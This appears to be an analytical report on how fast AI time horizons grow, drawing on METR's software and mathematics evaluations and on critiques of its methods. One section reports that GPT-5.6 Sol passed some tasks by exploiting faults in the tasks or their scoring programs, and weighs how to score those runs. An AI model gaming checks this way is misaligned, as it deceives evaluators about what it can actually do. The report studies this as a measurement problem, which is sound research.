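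The horizons depend heavily on the number of human solvers. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours against the single fastest solver and 107 hours against the fastest fifty. The growth rate is less sensitive to this number, at least for small groups. Going from one solver to ten makes a typical problem 2.4 times longer and GPT-5.4's horizon 2.7 times longer, so the whole scale shifts by a similar factor. Going to fifty lengthens hard problems much more than easy ones, which would make growth look faster, but many of the fifty probably started late.

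Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, especially on recent problems. That would make those problems look shorter than they are for an unaided person. Only the newer models attempted the latest problems, so this would lower their estimated horizons and make the study understate growth.

The results partly reflect programming ability, because models could run code up to 200 times per attempt, and writing the program can take up much of the time a person needs to solve a problem. The results also depend on how a model is set up. GPT-5's horizon rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours when it ran inside an agent, a program that let it break problems down and retry. Some of these agents could also submit an answer and learn whether it was right. Holmes and Schmitt left agents out of the trend to isolate progress in the underlying models.

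### Mathematics without written reasoning

The models with these horizons write out their working before they answer, and their horizons would be far shorter if they had to answer at once. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three small open models 800 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The models reasoned step by step in one condition and had to answer directly in the other, within 32 tokens (pieces of words) for GSM8K and 64 for MATH.

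| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23% | 91% | 17% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 74% | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40% | 94% | 32% | 87% |

METR's assumed slope converts these gaps into rough horizon ratios. On MATH, written steps raised the largest model's odds of success about 15-fold. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.7, and dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 4.5 doublings, so the horizon is about 22 times longer with written steps. If all problems on a test are treated as equally long, human time cancels out and need not be estimated. The six comparisons give ratios of 22 to 61, or 16 to 21 months of progress at tenfold growth a year.

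Nobody has checked that a slope of 0.6 holds for direct answers, so only the order of magnitude is informative. Still, model size makes a much smaller difference by the same calculation. Qwen-2.5-32B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5-7B, but its horizon for direct answers is only about 2.5 times as long.

A likely reason is that a language model has a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, it passes its input through these layers once, and each layer can build only on the results of the layer below. This limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Writing a token and reading it back gives the model another pass that can build on the last one, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can chain together 1,000 passes.

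*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reasoning models rely on the reasoning they write out. The researchers had open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write out their reasoning on MATH and AIME problems, then erased it and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the text, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. This suggests that the models solve the problem while writing and then copy the answer from the text.

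The theory does not predict the size of these drops. He and colleagues prove limits for tasks whose inputs can grow without bound, and the best possible accuracy on MATH or AIME without written reasoning is unknown. Kurtulush calculates that a related theorem would apply to the Qwen and Llama models only for prompts too long to physically exist. Training the models to answer directly might also shrink the drops, since they had learned to solve problems in writing.

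These experiments compare conditions at one point in time, so they don't give a growth rate. Epoch AI has compared progress over time in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, and in other language models, which usually write out far fewer steps. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics tests into one index, based on which questions each model gets right. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in the index and then a trend two to three times steeper than that of other models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also reports fairly slow progress among non-reasoning models on AIME-style exams.

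The index isn't measured in minutes. If equal steps on it correspond to equal ratios of human time, and reasoning models' time horizons grew tenfold a year, then other models' time horizons grew only 2x to 3x a year. This estimate is rough at best, because several other curves fit Epoch AI's data almost as well as the two separate trends.

Part of the 16x in METR's AIME estimate comes from the one-off jump that followed OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models in September 2024, in the middle of the period the estimate covers. The jump can't explain the even faster growth on Project Euler, because that series starts in March 2025 with a model that already reasoned at length.

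### Difficulty ratings as an alternative to minutes

Epoch AI's ten-point difficulty scale avoids using human times, which cause much of the uncertainty, by combining two sets of ratings. The training company Art of Problem Solving rates whole competitions and groups of questions within them, and Epoch AI uses these ratings for the AIME. For olympiad problems, it uses Evan Chen's MOHS ratings of individual problems. It counts 5 to 15 on his scale as 7, 20 to 35 as 8, and 40 to 50 as 9. Chen (2025) warns in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* that his ratings are subjective.

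The scale is good at showing where models fail and why. GPT-5 often failed on problems rated 6 but solved each at least once in four tries, so it lacked reliability more than ability. But the samples are very small, with four problems rated 6 and two rated 9. To get more evidence near level 6, Epoch AI added 15 problems from HMMT, a student-run contest, and GPT-5 scored 78% on them.

Ratings can't replace times in minutes as a measure of growth. In its 2025 evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch AI noted that a year earlier, models could solve only the easiest problems on AIME-style contests. By August 2025, they could solve nearly all the problems. From the first AIME question to the last, Kwa's original times rise fivefold, while his adjusted times rise almost fiftyfold. The ratings are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two sets of times.

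It may be possible to estimate how long a task takes humans from its difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates tasks' difficulty based on which models solve them, and compares these estimates with METR's human completion times. The logarithm of human time rose steadily with difficulty, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Applying this method to competition mathematics would require measured times for a good sample of the problems, which METR lacked for the AIME.

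### Whether the estimates support tenfold growth

| Study | Human reference group | 50% horizon | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, AIME-style exams | Estimated times for a contestant scoring about 10 of 15 | 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025 (range for several fields) | 16x, or about 3x without the adjustment for failure |
| METR, MATH | One former contestant, who timed himself | Same range | 4x to 64x (range for several fields) |
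| Holmes and Schmitt, Project Euler | Five fastest solvers of each problem | 4.3 hours in March 2026 | 29x |
| Kurtulush, direct answers to GSM8K and MATH | None | 22 to 61 times shorter than with written steps | Not measured |
| Epoch AI, difficulty ratings | Judgment of contest experts | None | Not defined |

"Roughly tenfold" is a reasonable order of magnitude for models that reason in writing. The two estimates for these models are 16x and 29x, but they cover short periods, and the AIME figure could be as low as 3x under equally defensible assumptions about how long humans take. Dating Wei's four tests gave 6x to 8x over a longer period that mostly predates reasoning models. These results fit a rate of about tenfold, with an uncertainty of around threefold either way. Testing more models would do little to narrow that range for the AIME, but timing a few dozen contestants on individual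 questions and recording who fails would help much more.

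## Growth rates in software and other fields

METR's software series covers more years than any of the mathematics estimates, and METR timed people on many of its tasks. On this evidence, tenfold growth per year is toward the fast end of the range. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR has since refitted the trend, and its doubling times now correspond to growth of between 3.6x and 17x a year.

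The table shows the fits that METR published in January 2026, when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1.

| Task collection | Start of fit | Doubling time in days | Confidence interval | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6x |
| TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for the oldest models | 2019 | 196 | None given | 3.6x |
| TH1 | 2023 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6x |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 7x |
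| TH1 | 2024 | 109 | None given | 10x |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 | None given | 17x |

METR rounds its 196-day doubling time to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, so the usual "3.3x a year" is slightly lower than the fit. One can cite METR for software horizons growing 3x, 7x, 10x or 17x a year. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* interprets the January update as tenfold annual growth, which lies between the two recent TH1.1 rates.

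### The starting year

Under TH1.1, moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 raises the horizon's growth rate from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings per year. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the starting year would make little difference.

There is fairly good evidence that growth has sped up somewhat since the early years. The interval for the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023 has a slow end of 161 days, which is still faster than the 196 days for the whole series. Tenfold growth per year, which means doubling every 110 days, is just inside the fast end of the same interval.

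The case for 17x is much weaker. TH1.1 includes only 11 record-setting models, and the fit from 2024 leaves out the earliest of them. That fit also starts right after eight months of almost no growth. Under TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes. A fit from 2023 includes this flat period, which accounts for much of the difference between 7x and 17x.

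Measuring growth from 2024 is easier to defend if something changed that year, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. But people proposed 2024 as a turning point after seeing the data, so a fast rate from that date is less surprising than it looks.

### The choice of tasks

METR kept 155 of the 170 TH1 tasks, revised some of them and added 73 others from HCAST. It mostly removed or changed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

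These changes lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon grows from 5.4 to 138 minutes under TH1, or 3.8x a year. For the same models and dates, it grows from 3.5 to 214 minutes under TH1.1, or 5.5x a year.

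The doubling time since 2023 under TH1.1, 131 days, is barely inside the TH1 interval. METR points out that these intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The estimated growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, and running more models on the same tasks would not change that.

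METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their TH1 horizons, which left the rate since 2019 unchanged. A straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than it fit the original.

METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. Between those two models, released 18 months apart, growth is 10x a year in Vivaria and 13x in Inspect. On the new tasks, the two frameworks gave nearly identical horizons for the three models METR ran in both, so METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Still, o3's horizon in METR's update ranges from 78 to 121 minutes, depending on the framework and the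 tasks.

Another weakness is that METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, compared with 6 of the 14 longest in TH1. ErnestScribbler found that errors in these times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons.

### Models near the limit of the tasks

TH1.1 narrowed the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, with the upper end of the model's confidence interval falling from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the uncertainty grew again.

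Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 214 minutes, so growth since then would be 5x a year if the estimate were 8 hours and 31x if it were 20. The range narrows to between 5.4x and 7.4x when growth is measured from GPT-4, because the error is spread over almost three years. Claims about growth in the last few months are therefore far less reliable than those about the last few years.

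METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling. If it applied in full to the last model in a two-year series growing 17x a year, the rate would fall to about 15x. The correction matters when comparing individual models, but it is too small to explain the gap between 17x and 10x.

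In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She notes that there are few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

The selection of models can also exaggerate growth. METR fits its trend to models that were the best when released, so a model is more likely to be included if its horizon is overestimated by chance, and may be left out if it is underestimated. This bias is probably larger for recent models, whose horizons are less certain. Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. At that pace, horizons would grow 64x a year, but at least part of the gap could be noise.

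Mixing task collections can also change the list of record holders. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 173 minutes on TH1, compared with 138 for GPT-5. METR did not rerun GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1.1, where GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. Using the newest available figure for each model would therefore make the later model look worse.

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper edge of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours. The hardest TH1.1 tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. The results of models with 16-hour and 40-hour horizons would differ on only a handful of tasks, so a trend line that ends with Mythos Preview is weak evidence of whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

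### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated when it passed a task by exploiting a fault in the task or its scoring program instead of doing the work.

Counting these runs as failures lowers the fitted curve, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out gives a result in between. None of these choices is clearly right. Counting a run as a failure is too harsh if the model could have done the task without the shortcut, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when it is stuck.

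The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 25 times the lowest, 11 hours. That difference is 4.6 doublings, or almost 17 months of progress at tenfold growth a year. At 11 hours, the model is behind Opus 4.6 and sets no record, so it doesn't affect the trend. At 71 hours, it is far ahead of every earlier model. Both 71 and 270 hours are much longer than METR's hardest tasks, so they depend on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

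Scoring cheating consistently would make models easier to compare. But if newer models cheat more often than older ones, growth would still look faster when cheating counts as success than when it counts as failure.

### TH2 and the tenfold rate

Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026. The reported doubling time across TH1.1 and TH2 tasks is about 3.6 months, or almost exactly tenfold growth a year. This is longer than the 89 days METR found for TH1.1 since 2024, but nearly identical to the 109 days for TH1 over the same period.

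The 17x and 10x rates come from different tasks, and the earlier 17x rate was based on few models and on values from before the March correction, so the drop does not mean that AI progress slowed. TH1.1 contains most of the TH1 tasks, so the TH2 estimate does not come from an independent set. This makes the agreement with TH1 weaker evidence, though it is still reassuring.

The longer tasks should help with saturation, but their human completion times are less certain. Measuring these times is expensive. METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. About half of METR's earlier baseline attempts outside SWAA failed. At that rate, each successful attempt would cost around $16,000, and METR would want several for each task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

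Errors in the estimated human times for the longest tasks distort the growth rate because they affect new models' horizons but not old models'. Suppose the measured horizon has grown tenfold in a year. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimated, the actual growth is 5x, and if they take twice as long, it is 20x. Over three years of tenfold annual growth, the same errors would give about 8x and 13x a year. A rate of about tenfold a year since 2024 is therefore a reasonable summary for well-defined software tasks, but the data are also consistent with 7x or 13x. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

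### Growth at 80% success

All of these rates are for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon grows at the same rate only if the slope stays the same. If the slope falls as models improve, the 80% horizon grows more slowly.

Opus 4.5, for example, had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under TH1, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.4 instead of the usual 0.6.

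The next models reversed this. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of METR's chart and of forecasts based on it. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon and nine times Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, though the task collection also changed. Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon follows a smooth trend from one model to the next.

Data from actual work show a similar difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band gives a rough horizon for each month.

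| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5x |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.5x |

With only two bands, each curve passes exactly through its two points, so the data can't show whether the curve is the right shape. The 80% horizons are also far below the shortest tasks used here. Even so, the October figure happens to match the critique's own estimate of 16 minutes, which it adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The critique concludes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend in METR's chart.

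The 50% horizon grew faster, by about 5x a year, which is still only half the tenfold rate. This does not refute METR's result, since OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take humans, and its researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the year went on. If they handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate the agents' improvement. The gap between 5x and 1.5x comes entirely from the choice of success level, so a claim of tenfold growth per year needs to specify one.

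### Computer use

In METR's 2025 comparison of fields, AI models had unusually short time horizons for operating a computer, but these horizons grew about as fast as those in software and mathematics.

METR used two tests of this skill. In OSWorld, a model sees images of a desktop and controls the mouse and keyboard. In WebArena, it works on websites and can read the structure of each page. In March 2025, the best horizons on these tests were about 50 times shorter than the 50 to 200 minutes in software and mathematics, which implies roughly one to four minutes.

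A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. METR put computer use about two years behind software, which fits a doubling time of a little over four months. If task lengths in both fields keep growing at this rate, the gap in minutes will widen but the delay will stay at about two years.

The short horizons may partly reflect poor tools. The OSWorld paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. Better clicking could lengthen the horizon quickly without any improvement in planning. But METR notes that this may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena.

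The growth rate for OSWorld is also uncertain because METR had only overall scores. It based human times on the length of recorded demonstrations, lengthened them because people succeeded only 72% of the time, and assumed a slope of 0.6. If the true slope were 1.2, the same improvement in scores would represent about half as many doublings, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. Results for individual tasks would resolve this uncertainty, and METR lists them among the data it most wants.

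### Self-driving

The time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. This means it doubled every 20 months, or grew 1.5x a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take five and a half years.

METR measured the horizon for driving differently because driving has no natural task length. It calculated the horizon from the mean time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a drive lasting 0.69 times this average has a 50% chance of finishing without one. Doubling the horizon therefore means halving the failure rate, as when reliability rises from 98% to 99%. Most software tests instead measure whether a model can do a task half the time.

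Self-driving is also the only field in METR's comparison whose data don't come from a benchmark. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, since they are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. It doesn't know whether this lengthens benchmark horizons by a constant factor or makes them grow faster. One company's driving system isn't enough to answer that question, especially since driving differs from office work in many other ways. But its slow improvement makes it harder to assume that fields outside software will improve at the same rate as software.

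### Fields without a usable growth rate

For some tests, METR could not calculate a meaningful rate. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept declining this gradually, it would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR rejected that figure as a time horizon because a longer video doesn't necessarily make the question harder, and a person can skip through it. It excluded tests from the main comparison if the slope of the decline in accuracy with length was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

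Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field METR could measure. However, people may tend to build benchmarks where AI is about to improve, in which case the comparison would miss fields where it is not improving. METR had few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. Its tests also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which it describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

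## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

Tenfold yearly growth in the time horizon represents steady progress only if each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. METR's logistic curve assumes that it does, so each doubling of a task's length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from 3 to 6 minutes or from 3 to 6 hours. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian checked this assumption against METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

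### Replacing the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian keep METR's formula but convert a task's length t into difficulty with a function f, whose shape they estimate from the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability and β is the slope. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end, and require only that it never falls as tasks get longer. They hold β constant across models. All the models also share one f, so its shape reflects the tasks rather than the quirks of a single model.

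Another version of the analysis uses item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models pass it. A task's difficulty is a function of how long it takes people, plus one deviation for its family of related tasks and another for the task itself. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, and human time predicts only the average. This version also allows for the tendency of a model's repeated runs on a task to agree. If runs were independent and the straight-line fit gave the right probabilities, a model's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time, but they actually do so 83% of the time.

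Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by holding back a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Both versions with a curved f did better than the straight line on all 12 of their scores. Most of the gain comes from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference is within the margin of error. For the strongest models, the three fits are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than it affects estimates of current horizons.

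The step from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.2 units of difficulty in the flat stretch, which includes the first step, and 1 unit outside it. Each step is about 3.3 doublings, so the first requires 0.7 units of extra ability and the second requires 3.3, five times as much. On METR's chart, both steps have the same height. In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability also lengthens the horizon a lot, so a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more able than one with a 4-minute horizon.

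Nguyen and Fithian leave open whether difficulty in this range is hard to predict by any means or whether human time is just the wrong predictor. Human time may be a poor predictor because it includes the time METR's baseliners spent on instructions and submission, which would make a short task longer without making it much harder for a model.

None of this refutes the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge. When they plotted the models' abilities α and rescaled them to minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Equal steps in α multiply the odds of success on a given task by equal factors, which is a reasonable definition of equal progress. So METR's chart still works as a chart of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are wrong, mainly between 2 and 30 minutes.

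### A tenfold step in mathematics

Wei's sequence has three tenfold steps in task length, from GSM8K (0.1 minutes) to MATH (1 minute) to AIME (10 minutes) to the IMO (100 minutes). Suppose that longer mathematics problems were no harder for AI over the same range of lengths as in software. Measured in doublings, that range would cover none of the step from GSM8K to MATH, about 70% of the step from MATH to AIME, and about half of the step from AIME to the IMO. MATH to AIME should then have been the easiest step. It was the slowest by the 50% rule but much faster than the step before it by the 90% rule, so the dates can't settle whether mathematics follows the same pattern as software.

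There are also good reasons not to apply the software result beyond software. The function f describes METR's particular tasks at each length. If the flat stretch comes from time people spend reading instructions and learning unfamiliar tools, contest problems would lack it, since they take a few lines to state. And a task that takes one of Wei's "top humans" ten minutes differs in difficulty from one that takes ten minutes for a contractor who has never seen the code.

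Mathematics could have a flat stretch elsewhere, where longer problems are barely harder for models, or a steep one where problems begin to require proofs instead of short answers. Testing this would require measured human times for individual problems and models' results on the same problems. With METR's estimated times for AIME questions, the slope relating success to problem length was similar for weak and strong models. That is mild evidence against a long flat stretch, because a model whose horizon fell inside one would have an unusually shallow slope.

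### Tests where length predicts difficulty well or badly

Each time a task's length doubles, the odds of failure grow 1.8-fold at METR's average slope of 0.6, but only 1.28-fold at a slope of 0.25, METR's cutoff for a meaningful horizon.

LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming problems, has a slope much higher than 0.6, far above that cutoff. METR suspects that the test's hard problems are harder in ways other than length, so a long solving time may partly reflect the need for a clever idea.

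At the other extreme, the length of a video has little effect on how well models answer questions about it. On LongVideoBench, whose videos last from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score drops by only 10% from the shortest group to the longest, and models usually do worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. However, video length is only a stand-in for the time people take to answer, and METR found no human timings to test whether that time predicts difficulty better.

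On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the time people needed appeared to predict difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but badly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As models approach a perfect score, they no longer do much worse on questions that take people longer. Faulty questions are one possible reason, since a strong model's few remaining errors would then have little to do with length. METR listed this possibility as something to investigate. The sample is also small and covers a narrow range of times.

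The most awkward case for METR is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, and the work resembles METR's own tasks, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's note on the measure's limits that he still didn't know why.

METR's explanation for the video results is that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. Length should predict difficulty when longer tasks have more steps and every step has to succeed.

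### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a formula. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far into the task it is. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A model that can do a day's work half the time can do two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

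If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of h has a horizon of h × log₂(1/p) at success rate p. Under the logistic curve, its horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(0.693/β), where β is the curve's slope per doubling of task length. The table shows both horizons for h = 100 minutes.

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 87 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
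| 80% horizon | 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Success on a 200-minute task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 400-minute task | 6% | 23% |

Ord's curve predicts more success than the other curve on short tasks and much less on long ones. The curves' 80% horizons differ by a factor of 1.6 and their 99% horizons by a factor of 3. There are no measurements at 99%, so the gap there comes entirely from the choice of curve.

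Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, not far from the 0.32 that Ord's formula gives. Most of the models METR tested had a wider gap between the two horizons. Part of the gap may be an artifact of the logistic fit. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons with all its results on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

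A constant failure rate also implies that horizons at every success level grow at the same pace, because each is a fixed fraction of h. This fits METR's original data, in which Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%. Later models such as Opus 4.5, which has an unusually short 80% horizon, fit less well.

The people METR timed did not fit the formula either. Ord noted that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. His rule squares the success rate with each doubling of length, which predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. He gives 6% because he mistakenly halves the rate instead. People may have done better than predicted because they recover from mistakes better than AI models do. But the human data also pool engineers of different ability, and the stronger engineers would keep the average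 up on long tasks.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord no longer holds that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which generalize Ord's formula by letting the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. In Hamilton's fits, the rate fell for leading models and fell even more steeply for people, and Ord concluded that AI agents' failure rates do decline during a task.

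Zhao argues that a success curve cannot show that a model becomes more dependable as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 300 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 56% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 29% of four-hour tasks. A model with a single half-life and the same 56% success rate at one hour would succeed on 31% of two-hour tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks. The first model seems to become more dependable because almost all of its successes at four hours are on the easier tasks, but its failure rate on each task is constant. Ord had made the same point in a footnote to his original paper.

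Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, the chance of passing a 30-minute task twice in a row should equal the chance of passing an equally tricky one-hour task once. By the same logic, requiring four successes in a row should make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which it became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

Runs of the same task agree with each other more than a constant or falling failure rate would allow. For five leading models on TH1, Zhao's intervals rule out such a rate, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. On TH1.1, whether they do depends on how METR obtained the human times. Failure may become more likely as a task goes on, or human time may measure difficulty only loosely, so that a model nearly always passes some tasks of a given length and nearly always fails others. The second explanation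 seems simpler, given that the runs all pass or all fail in 83% of run sets, but testing it would require the same task at several lengths.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length also matter for the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss includes them in his model in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. An AI model then has one success curve for a task of typical difficulty and a shallower one for a task picked at random, because the random task may be unusually hard. Zhao reports that the choice between these two curves changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The choice of curve matters less at 50% success. METR's reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also points out that many curves other than the logistic give an exponential trend.

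### Errors that shift every horizon

Human completion times are uncertain, and Witkin criticizes them most harshly in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. He argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by taking longer.

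METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, but its bonuses reduced that incentive. A baseliner who succeeded also received half the hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest one received the full rate for that time. At $80 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the success bonus is $160 and the speed bonus is $320, while taking an extra hour earns $80. Slowing down therefore pays only for someone who has little chance of being fastest, though on a hard task that could be most people. METR also asked baseliners to work as quickly as possible.

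In a January 2026 note, METR discussed some of the same issues as Witkin's critique, published that month, but did not name him. It conceded that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions could change horizons by more than 25%. METR's page on time horizons adds that its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because people doing such work in their own jobs know the context. But METR's main defense is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon, and that uniformly slow baseliners would not change that rate.

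The small number of attempts also does limited damage. METR estimated in its note on modeling choices that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.8, and many of the remaining errors cancel out across more than 200 tasks. Witkin's complaint about a shared social circle is harder to answer by averaging, because errors that everyone shares don't cancel.

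The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, dated 29 November 2026, estimates the effects of both kinds of error. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. A model with a reported horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon of about 4 or 23 hours.

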